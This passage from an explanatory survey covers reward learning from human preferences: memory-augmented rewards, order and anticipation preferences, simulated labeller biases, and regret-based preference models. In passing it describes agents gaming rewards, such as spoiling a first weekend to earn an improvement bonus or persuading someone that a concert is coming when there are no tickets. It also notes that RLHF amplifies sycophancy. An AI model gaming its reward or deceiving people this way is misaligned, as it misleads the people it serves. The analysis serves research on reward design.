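A reward machine is one of several ways to add memory. It has a fixed number of memory states, such as "Italian last night" and "something else last night", and moves between them as events occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, and extends them to handle noisy rewards. Standard reward machines need a labelling function to turn observations into events, but *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes that requirement.

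A running total tracks quantities better than a short list of memory states. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running quantity called a stock to the state. According to Abel and Ho, this allows goals such as keeping a total within a range. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a running total to keep an agent within a constraint. Its rewards are bounded and based on changes in a function of the running total, whereas an earlier method made the reward minus infinity once the agent broke the constraint.

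A practical drawback of including past rewards in an agent's state is that the agent needs to receive rewards for as long as it operates, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. An ordinary agent no longer needs them once it has finished learning.

In their example, an agent has two objectives, and its score is the lower of the two totals. The first step earns 4 on one objective at random, and the agent then chooses which objective earns 4 on the second step. An agent that knows which objective earned 4 first chooses the other and always scores 4. An agent that doesn't know picks the same objective half the time, which scores 0, so it averages 2. Replacing the missing reward with a learned prediction doesn't help, because the prediction is 2 for each objective. This agent should instead take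 a different route that always earns 3 on both.

Similarly, an agent that spreads out someone's treats has to keep finding out how much the person enjoyed each one, long after training has ended.

### Paying for each step up

A tempting shortcut is to pay the agent a bonus of b for each unit by which one weekend is better than the last. Over n weekends the bonuses add up to

b[(u₂ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)] = b(uₙ − u₁)

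The middle weekends cancel out of the total bonus. The bonus adds b to the weight on the last weekend and subtracts b from the weight on the first, so the agent has less reason to make the first weekend good. With b at 0.5, it would give up one unit of enjoyment on the first weekend for anything over a third of a unit on the last. With b above 1, it scores higher by making the first weekend worse, even if no other weekend improves. At b = 2, the series 5, 5, 5 scores 15, while 0, 5, 5 scores 20.

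Rewarding rises without penalizing falls creates another problem. The series 0, 5, 0, 5 rises by 10 in total and 0, 5, 5, 5 rises by only 5, so with b above 1 the agent prefers the first. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner whose goal is to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and speed up.

They cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on extra rewards that help an agent learn. Such a reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it equals the change in some function, called a potential, over each step. The step-up bonus is such a change, but it still alters behaviour because the agent controls both u₁ and uₙ, which don't cancel when the bonuses are added up.

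Designers can remove the agent's incentive to spoil the first weekend by measuring that weekend against a fixed baseline. The total bonus is then b times the amount by which the last weekend exceeds the baseline, so it rewards a good ending. If they also penalize the agent for returning to the baseline afterwards, the total is zero and the bonus doesn't affect any choice. Neither version produces the steadily rising weights of the 1993 model.

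### Anticipation needs the person's beliefs

How much someone savours Friday's concert on Monday depends on what they expect on Monday. Two weeks can contain the same events, including the concert, even if the person knew about it all week in one and was surprised by it in the other. A reward based only on the events would be the same for both weeks. It would also miss the savouring of a concert that the organisers later cancelled.

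The designer can include savouring by adding the person's beliefs to the state. Each day's reward might then be the utility of that day's events plus α × p × U, where α is vividness, p is the probability the person assigns to the concert happening, and U is the concert's utility. If U is 10, α is 0.05 and the person is certain the concert will happen, savouring adds 0.5 a day, or 3.5 over a week.

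Recording beliefs in histories can also repair a failure of the first four axioms. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, men facing an even chance of a shock were more anxious than the average of their anxiety when they knew it was coming and when they knew it wasn't. If histories record only the shocks, the gamble is worth less than the average of its outcomes, which the axioms rule out. If histories also record what the men knew, avoiding a shock after being uncertain and avoiding one after being told it wasn't coming are different outcomes with different utilities, and the gamble's value can again equal the average of its outcomes. Bowling and colleagues' framework allows this because the designer can base the reward on things the agent does not observe.

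Every addition to the state gives a learning algorithm more to estimate. The table shows how many separate rewards the algorithm has to estimate for three kinds of dinner over five weekends if it assumes nothing about how the rewards are related.

| What the reward depends on | Rewards to learn |
|---|---|
| The dinner | 3 |
| The dinner and the previous one | 12 |
| The dinner and the weekend | 15 |
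| The dinner, the weekend and the person's confidence in one future treat, in ten levels | 150 |
| The dinner and every earlier dinner | 363 |

This growth is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. A formula can reduce the number of values an algorithm needs. With the 1993 model's improvement term, it needs only three utilities and β instead of 15 separate rewards, but its estimates will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

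An algorithm can learn a history-dependent reward from comparisons if someone has already chosen which parts of the history to remember. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton, a simple machine that tracks an agent's progress through the steps of a task. The automaton ranks pairs of histories, and an algorithm learns a reward from the rankings. Because the state includes the automaton's memory, standard methods can learn tasks whose steps must come in a certain order. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than hand-designed rewards. But the automaton supplied both the memory and the judgements, whereas an algorithm learning from a person has to work out which parts of the past affect the person's choices. If the person's beliefs also matter, the algorithm has to ask about them or infer them, because a record of events doesn't include them.

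Including beliefs also gives the agent new incentives. In the concert example, it could earn the 3.5 by convincing the person that a concert is coming, even if there are no tickets. A penalty for disappointment larger than 3.5 would remove this gain. But with a penalty of 20, an agent with an 80% chance of getting tickets would do better to say nothing, because the expected penalty of 4 would outweigh the 3.5 from savouring.

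## Simulations of reward learning from people with unmodelled preferences

Suppose the person giving feedback cares about the order of events, but the designer adds neither a clock nor the person's beliefs to the state. The algorithm then has to fit the person's choices using only the features the reward function covers. Depending on how order relates to those features, it may learn nothing, underrate the person's consistency, or reward something the person doesn't care about.

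### Lost information

Take again the two clips that contain the same events in opposite orders. People pick the improving one 90% of the time, but the partial return model, with a Markov reward and no discounting, predicts 50%. Log loss measures how costly that prediction is. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time scores −ln(0.5) = 0.693. The best possible score comes from predicting 90% for the improving clip:

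−0.9 ln(0.9) − 0.1 ln(0.1) = 0.325

More data will not lower the algorithm's loss from 0.693 towards 0.325, because any set of rewards gives the two clips the same total. The agent therefore never learns that people like improvement, but for the same reason, these comparisons don't distort its estimates for the individual events.

### An underrated person

Now let the totals differ. Suppose a person's choices give a weight of 1 to the total and 2 to the order, so that the chance of picking clip A over clip B is

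P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[difference in total + 2 × order]))

where order is +1 if A improves and B declines, and −1 if the reverse is true. Clip A has the better total by 1. If A is also the improving clip, the bracket is 1 + 2 = 3 and the person picks A 95% of the time. If A is the declining clip, the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1 and they pick it 27% of the time.

If the two kinds of comparison are equally common, the person picks A 61% of the time overall. An algorithm that uses the totals but ignores order will estimate β as 0.45, the value at which a gap of 1 leads to picking A 61% of the time. The true β is 1, so the algorithm underestimates the person's consistency by more than half.

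If the algorithm doesn't know the totals and fixes β at 1, as the common formula does, it shrinks the gap to 0.45 instead. It still ranks clip A higher, so the error does no harm until the agent has to weigh these events against others. Suppose the clips show outings, and the same person also compares single paintings, where order doesn't matter. The algorithm would correctly estimate a gap of 1 between two paintings. An agent that could afford the better painting or the better outing, but not both, would then buy the painting, although the person values the two improvements equally.

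### The wrong reward

Order can also correlate with a visible feature. Suppose the totals are equal again and the person picks the improving clip 88% of the time. In nine pairs out of ten, only the improving clip has a scene after dark, and in the tenth only the declining clip does. The person doesn't care about darkness, but the clip with the dark scene still wins 80% of the time, and the algorithm can fit these choices by assigning darkness a reward of 1.4.

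The log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.494, so a developer who watched only that score would think the model was improving. But the agent would give up 1.4 units of real enjoyment to move an event into the evening, even when the event is a single dinner and there is no sequence to improve. The mistake resembles Loewenstein's misestimated discount rates, because in both cases the prediction fits the data but fails elsewhere.

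More comparisons of the same kind only reduce the algorithm's uncertainty around the 1.4. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about language models. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random error in their labels, but a consistent bias pushes the learned reward in one direction, and a larger dataset does not reliably prevent that. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result for flattery. A single statistic, which measures how strongly labellers favour responses that agree with the user, determines whether the learned reward favours agreement.

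Removing errors from the data may not help either. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated people whose errors depended on what the clips contained, then applied a leading method for removing uniform errors. Some of these errors were harder to detect because they were correlated with features of the clips.

### Which biases researchers have simulated

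A real person's true reward function is unknown, so we can't measure how close an algorithm came to recovering it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore wrote programs that pursue a known reward with a known bias, and measured how well an algorithm could recover the reward from the programs' behaviour. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used similar programs to test whether adjusting β is enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how badly a small error in the model of the person can distort the inferred reward. Earlier, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had tried to get an algorithm to learn the bias itself.

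| Study | Simulated departures from rational choice |
|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, overconfidence, underconfidence, random error |
| Chan and colleagues | Random error, illusion of control, optimism or pessimism, loss aversion, attention to extremes, two kinds of short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Short-sightedness, attention to extremes, optimism or pessimism |
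| Hong and colleagues | False beliefs about how the environment works, short-sightedness, not having finished learning the task |

The simulations by Chan and colleagues don't include savouring, dread or a preference for improvement. The

closest bias they include is attention to extremes, which they based on evidence that people neglect duration. In the pure form of this bias, a person cares only about the best moment of an episode, regardless of when it comes. In weaker forms, the person prefers to have the best moment first. At the middle setting, a reward of 1 followed by 2 is worth 1.5, while 2 followed by 1 is worth 2. Short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting also favour early rewards.

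The results therefore apply to anticipation only by analogy. The same equations could include savouring as an extra reward at each step, proportional to the value still to come, but none of the four studies tested this.

### What a wrong model of the person costs

Chan and colleagues mainly warn against treating a systematic bias as random error. In small random environments, an algorithm that assumed Boltzmann rationality often did worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. The algorithm treats this as evidence that the further reward isn't much better.

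The same thing can happen with order. Suppose someone values a French dinner at 10 and a Greek one at 5, and has a preference for improvement of 0.28, the average that Loewenstein and Prelec estimated. With β at 1, they put the French dinner second about 80% of the time.

| What the algorithm assumes | What it infers from the 80% |
|---|---|
| Preference for improvement of 0.28 | French is better by 5 |
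| Preference for improvement of 0.2 | French is better by 7 |
| Discounting of 10% a period | Greek is better by 14 |

An algorithm that assumes the right kind of preference but the wrong strength still ranks the dinners correctly. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming random error, at least for the biases they simulated.

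Their more surprising finding is that a bias can make behaviour more informative, provided the algorithm models it correctly. Someone indifferent to order would put the two dinners in either order, revealing nothing about which they liked better. Chan and colleagues show the effect with a driver merging between two cars, who has one of four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, but one who plans three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them. Complete knowledge of the reward would amount to 1.386 units of information, of which the short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied 0.696 and the far-sighted driver's supplied 0.004.

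In the small random environments, given enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion led to better reward learning at some strength than perfect rationality did. The algorithm knew the bias exactly, so this result shows the potential gain from modelling order preferences rather than what current systems achieve.

No model of a person will be exact, and Hong and colleagues asked how much that matters. They first prove a pessimistic result for environments with continuous actions. For any dataset and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that limit and whose inferred reward is badly wrong. But the proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

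The second theorem is more reassuring. It adds the assumption, roughly, that raising the value of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most (2/c) times the average error in the model of the person, where c reflects how sharply choices respond to the reward. Experiments with simulated biases fitted this pattern. So did an experiment in which ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model of them became more accurate.

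The theorem offers no guarantee for two clips that differ only in order, because the choice between them does not depend on the rewards and c is therefore zero. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough is known about the person for the data to identify one true reward, so they do not address the problem of separating values from biases.

### Adjusting the error level

A simpler response is to keep the usual formula and estimate β instead of fixing it. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm first estimated β from feedback on four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. For demonstrations, estimating β worked better than setting it to 1 when the simulated person was short-sighted or attended to extremes, but made no difference when the person was optimistic or pessimistic. An algorithm with the true model of the bias often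 did far better than either approach.

They also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. With β at 5, for example, the formula gives a chance of less than 1% that someone picks a clip whose total is lower by 1, so a single choice of that kind makes the algorithm nearly rule out the true reward. A study with seven people gave some support for estimating β. Doing so improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, and did not harm learning from comparisons, which people found easy.

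For the underrated person, then, an estimate of 0.45 is safer than assuming 1. But it doesn't improve the estimated reward for darkness, and with plenty of data it makes that estimate worse, because with β at 0.45 the algorithm has to raise the reward from 1.4 to 3.1 to explain the same 80% of choices. A low β makes an algorithm cautious when it has five pieces of feedback, but that caution disappears when it has thousands that all lean the same way.

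Horter and colleagues lower β only for the choices that a language model flags as possibly biased. They trained models on data in which biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one. On the larger of their two tests, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with β adjusted for each label.

The method depends on how well its judge recognises bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also used questions with answers they could treat as correct, whereas nobody can mark a preference for improvement right or wrong in that way.

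The method could reverse a person's preferences about order. Suppose 90 labels favour the improving clip and 10 favour the declining one, and the reward model can represent order. If the judge flags the 90 as suspect and cuts their β to 0.05, the algorithm will infer that the person prefers decline and predict that they will choose improvement only 23% of the time. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism.

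### Telling structure from random error

Before deciding what to do about an order preference, developers can check for one, most simply by comparing clips that show the same events in opposite orders. If order made no difference, the clip that improves over time would win at least nine of ten comparisons only about 1% of the time. Developers can apply the same test to human labels of recorded behaviour if the clips include such pairs.

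When the totals differ, splitting the comparisons by order is enough to rule out random error as the only explanation. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses the better clip with probability at least one half, whatever β is. The underrated person chose the better clip 27% of the time when that clip declined, which random error alone cannot produce in the long run.

Another sign is that the estimate of β changes with the difference between the totals. For this person it would be 0.45 when the totals differ by 1, 0.61 when they differ by 3 and 0.74 when they differ by 5, because a large enough difference outweighs the preference about order. If all the errors were Boltzmann errors, the estimate would stay the same. Other kinds of error can also make it change, so a changing estimate is not enough to show that the person cares about order. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts Boltzmann errors,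 which occur mostly in close comparisons, with labels flipped at random, which affect easy and hard comparisons alike.

To catch the mistaken reward for darkness, a developer needs some improving clips that end in daylight, paired with declining clips that have a dark scene. The learned reward predicts that the person will pick the improving clip in 20% of these comparisons, but the person picks it in 88%.

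Repeated choices are informative too. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. Boltzmann rationality, which models people as choosing with random error, treats each day separately, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that each person picks one way of behaving and sticks to it, and that better ways are more likely to be picked. After four days, their model predicts route A. In a cooperative cooking game, it predicted real players' actions far better than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data.

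Their method assumes the reward is known, so it treats choosing route A as a consistent mistake. But the person may take route A for its view of the river, in which case the assumed reward is wrong. Watching the person for another four days would not show which explanation is correct.

### Values or biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An algorithm has only the behaviour, p(R), to learn from. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Even complete data on what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function.

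Someone who always books their favourite dinner last fits at least three descriptions.

| What they want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| The best dinner last | They do what they want |
| The best dinner first | They do the opposite of what they want |
| Neither order in particular | They follow a fixed habit |

The usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner, and find that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. Explaining behaviour as a fixed habit with no wants takes hardly more code than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic account would probably be longer than either, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it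 applies. They argue for this last claim but do not prove it.

In one example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. An observer who knew the steps in Alice's reasoning, and what those steps referred to, could tell which reward function she has.

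Shah and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. They trained a neural network to act as the planner for twelve simulated people moving around a grid, and inferred the rewards from their behaviour. When they trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, and an agent that pursued them earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what a fully rational person would do in a new layout. It was 72% accurate, while the others reached at most 64%. The 2.6% was the same for all twelve people, which suggests that the network had learned to imitate each person without inferring any particular preferences for them.

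Extra assumptions made a large difference.

| What the algorithm assumed or knew | Average, all twelve people | Noisy hyperbolic discounters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about competence or rewards | 3% | 3% |
| People are perfectly rational | 67% | 52% |
| People are rational apart from random error | 80% | 76% |
| People are close to rational, with a bias to learn | 86% | 76% |
| The true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 90% | 99% |

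The results in the last two rows also depend on people planning in the same way across similar tasks. For the noisy hyperbolic discounters, whose preferences depend on time, the benefit of learning the bias without any known rewards varied with the training method. Training the planner and the rewards together gave the 76% in the table, about the same as assuming random error, while training them in turn gave 81%. Learning the planner also lowered performance with a rational person, where an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, compared with less than 90% for the network.

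Recent work still relies on assumptions of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what they want. An observer who knows only that the person will eventually do well cannot always recover all their preferences, because the person's choices may reveal nothing about the options they reject. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives a guarantee, but it requires the person to know the exact value of every action.

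In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning horizon vary from moment to moment. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing data on 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method correctly predicted 65% of actions on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. It learned rewards consistent with those from the standard method, so it predicted behaviour better without finding different values. The model describes how far ahead people look, but has no term for how they feel about what they foresee. Measures of planning depth were correlated with anxiety and impulsivity, but these correlations cannot show whether dread affected anyone's choices.

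A designer studying order preferences can ask questions instead of making some of the assumptions. If someone still wants the best dinner last when they won't know the schedule until each dinner arrives, the reason can't be that they enjoy looking forward to a known date. Duffy and colleagues similarly removed one possible reason for preferring a rising salary by stating that pay would be the same afterwards.

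Questions like these narrow down the cause of a preference. Whether that cause counts as a value or a mistake depends on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which can't be derived from observation. Relying on the person's own judgment is one such assumption, and that judgment can depend on the order of the questions, as it did for Frederick and Loewenstein's Princeton students.

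## Human judgements of recorded behaviour in reward learning

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied real people rather than simulated labellers, whose preferences a programmer decides in advance. They recruited participants online, taught them what each event in clips of a delivery van was worth, and asked them to compare the clips. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could check which assumption about human judgement fitted the labels best.

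The van moves one cell at a time around a 10-by-10 grid. Each step costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin in the cell takes $1 off the cost, and a roadblock adds $1. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the run. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

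### Partial return and regret

The partial return model compares the total reward R inside each clip. The regret model also considers where the clip starts and where it ends:

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

V is the highest total the agent could still earn from a given state. The bracket is therefore the best overall total still possible after the behaviour in the clip, and regret is how much that behaviour cost compared with acting perfectly. A perfect clip has a regret of zero. The chance of picking clip A is

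P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

Suppose one clip shows the van driving along ordinary road from six steps away from the destination to three steps away, and another shows it driving the same stretch in the opposite direction. From six steps away, the highest total reward the van can get is 45, because it loses 1 on each of five steps and then gains 50. From three steps away, it is 48.

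| Clip | V(start) | Reward in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | 45 | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| Away from the destination | 48 | −3 | 45 | 6 |

The partial return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, since both cost $3, while the regret model gives the first clip a chance of more than 99%.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The partial return model predicts a preference for the first clip, because the scrape is shown and the crash is not, while the regret model predicts a preference for the second.

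When outcomes depend on chance, the full regret model scores each action by its average result. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying the ticket still counts as a bad decision.

### What the labels showed

Knox and colleagues found that, among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, the values of the start and end states still affected people's choices. The more a clip improved the van's prospects, the more often people chose it, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

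The regret model also predicted the labels better, though it still left a lot unexplained. Its log loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The geometric mean of the probability it assigned to the person's choice was 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

Both models led to near-optimal driving when the algorithm learned from large sets of labels. With small sets, the regret model succeeded more often. These results include a second batch of labels that the researchers collected specifically to help partial return. Without that batch, the agent trained with partial return did worse than one that moved at random.

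One problem is that comparisons of equally long clips can't be used to detect a constant added to every step's reward. If an algorithm adds 2 to each step's reward, both totals rise by the same amount and the partial return model predicts the same choices. But a step with a reward of −1 now has a reward of +1, so the agent does best by driving for ever without delivering anything. Regret does change when the constant changes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels generated by regret are enough to identify the best behaviour, but that labels generated by partial return sometimes are not.

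### Why a rising clip might win

Someone who saw only the choices between the two drives might conclude that people like improvement, because the van ends up better placed than it began. That improvement also counts in a clip's favour under the regret model, since regret falls as V rises between the start and the end of the clip. But V measures only what the van can still earn, so reordering the rewards inside a clip, without changing its start, end or total, would leave its regret the same.

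When a labeller picks the clip that gets better over time, there are at least three possible reasons:

- They like improvement for its own sake.
- They remember the end of the clip best, as in the peak-end studies.
- They expect the agent to carry on doing well, which is the same motive as expecting a rising salary to keep rising.

The delivery data cannot fully separate these explanations. Participants judged a van's earnings by a stated price list, which left little room for savouring or for a personal taste for improvement, so expectation is the most natural explanation. But a van close to its destination is also a pleasant last image, which may have influenced their judgements too.

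In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) divide situations into regions and score a clip by how many steps the agent spends in each, so the order of the steps cannot affect the score. They warn that a person watching a clip may give more weight to its later or more intense moments. To reduce this effect, they showed the two clips in each comparison side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit.

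Looping probably helps, since the last moment of each pass leads straight back to the first, but Bewley and Lecue thought it would be only a partial remedy and did not measure its effect. They considered expectation a more fundamental problem, because people may judge what the agent seems about to do, or what it nearly did. In their view, adding up separate moments is justified by mathematical convenience, since the psychological evidence for it is weak.

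### A comparison that could separate the reasons

An experiment could separate the three reasons by showing the same events in opposite orders and varying whether the run continues after the clip and whether people judge from memory. In the memory condition, they would see each video once. In the other, they would have a strip of still pictures showing every moment while they decided.

The events would have to be self-contained, such as a robot doing a series of unrelated chores well or badly. Reversing the order of events in a drive changes where the car ends up, so it would not be a fair test of order. The table gives invented results for how often people pick the rising clip, and possible reasons for them in each condition.

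| | Video seen once | All moments visible |
|---|---|---|
| Run continues after the clip | 90% (improvement, memory, expectation) | 82% (improvement, expectation) |
| Both runs end with the clip | 75% (improvement, memory) | 60% (improvement) |

We can measure each reason by converting the percentages to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale the logistic choice rule uses. This gives 2.20 and 1.52 in the top row, and 1.10 and 0.41 in the bottom row. Expectation contributes 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10, memory contributes 2.20 − 1.52 = 0.68, and improvement contributes the remaining 0.41. These add up to 2.19, almost the same as the 2.20 in the first condition. A large mismatch would mean that the reasons affect one another, for instance because a vivid ending makes people more confident about what comes next.

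One weakness of this experiment is that participants may not believe the run is over. Frederick and Loewenstein had the same doubt about telling survey respondents not to extrapolate. A stricter test would tell participants that the rising clip leads to a poor continuation and the falling clip to a good one. Anyone who still preferred the rising clip would need a reason other than what they expected to happen next.

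### Giving some moments more weight

Another approach is to let the algorithm learn which moments matter to labellers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the sum of rewards with a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to learn the rewards and the weights. Each reward can depend on everything in the clip up to that moment, while each weight can depend on the whole clip, including later moments.

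They trained this model and two alternatives on the same human labels, then used the learned rewards to train agents. The table shows average scores, where higher is better. The last column gives the results with the task's own reward, which was not available to the learning methods.

| Tasks | Markov reward, equal weights | History-dependent reward, older network | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
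|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Simulated walking and hopping | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The gain was large in the mazes and small for the robot arm, where the simple model did better on one of the four tasks. The older history-dependent network did little better than the Markov reward in the mazes and worse with the robot arm, so a memory of the past was not enough by itself. But Preference Transformer differs from both alternatives in several ways, so the scores don't show how much the unequal weights contributed. They also don't show that people favour endings, because the network can put weight on a critical moment anywhere in the clip.

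Kim and colleagues use the weights to predict which clip people will pick, but they train the agent on the rewards alone. Suppose a clip has rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the model gives these moments weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 2.3. If the same rewards come in the opposite order with the same weights, it is 1.7, so the model predicts that people will pick the rising clip 65% of the time. Without the weights, both orders earn 6, so the agent has no reason to produce the rising one rather than the other.

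Dropping the weights makes sense if they describe how attention and memory distort people's judgements. But if people actually want a good ending, dropping the weights discards a preference that the algorithm had learned to predict. We can't tell from the choice labels which is true. A history-dependent reward could also capture part of this preference, and the agent would then pursue that part.

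### Training labellers to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the labels people gave instead of the preference model. In experiments with the delivery van, they showed people each clip's partial return or regret, taught them to judge clips by one of these measures, or asked them to do so. They wanted to change how people turned their values into choices without changing the values.

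| Intervention | People per group | Labels moved towards partial return | Labels moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and labelling another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slight, not significant |

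The first intervention is impractical outside an experiment because it requires a known reward function. In the third intervention, people learned with the van and then labelled clips of a spaceship trying to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the combination of calculating regret and learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for change, since people with no special training already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

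In the wording experiment, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had small effects. In a later version with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the likely total after each clip. It significantly moved their labels towards regret, which was not the intended target.

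Labels that fit a model better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. When people learned to calculate partial return, their labels followed it more closely, but the agent trained on those labels did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problem that Knox and colleagues described. Getting people to follow the model more closely does not solve this problem, because there is information the model cannot use.

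None of these experiments compared the same events in opposite orders. Still, a displayed total would work against all three reasons for favouring a rising clip, because the total does not depend on memory, the future or the order of events. The question about immediate outcomes mainly addresses expectations about the future.

### What labellers believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that the labeller imagines perfect behaviour after the clip, but the labeller may know that the real agent is clumsy. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but not for a poor one. Their belief-based model therefore values each action by what would follow if the agent behaved as the labeller expects.

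They tested whether such beliefs matter in a driving simulator. One group first watched the car overtake safely and obey the traffic laws, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After quality checks, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the bad driving gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

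All groups judged clips from the same set, so the videos must have changed what people thought about the car. A preference for improvement or a better memory for endings would not explain the difference between groups, so this result is the clearest evidence here that expectation can affect labels, although the clips differed in caution rather than in order.

The agent also usually does better when the labeller has accurate beliefs about it. In a simulation with a cliff, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the labeller thought it did. When half the agent's moves were random, it scored an average of −7.4 with labels based on the correct belief and −8.5 with labels that assumed no random moves. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. At the other level, where 10% of moves were random, the agent did better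 when the labeller assumed none were.

They advise showing labellers ordinary, unselected runs of the current agent before the labellers judge it. A developer could use the same technique to manipulate people by showing them unrepresentative runs, for instance ones that hide the agent's failures so that people approve riskier behaviour.

### Two methods from 2026

Two recent training methods interpret labels as partly reflecting what people expect to happen after the clip ends. One of them, *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), assumes that people judge a clip by adding its discounted reward to a rough guess at the reward the agent shown will get afterwards. Labellers then only need to extrapolate from the behaviour they have seen, and don't have to work out the best possible behaviour.

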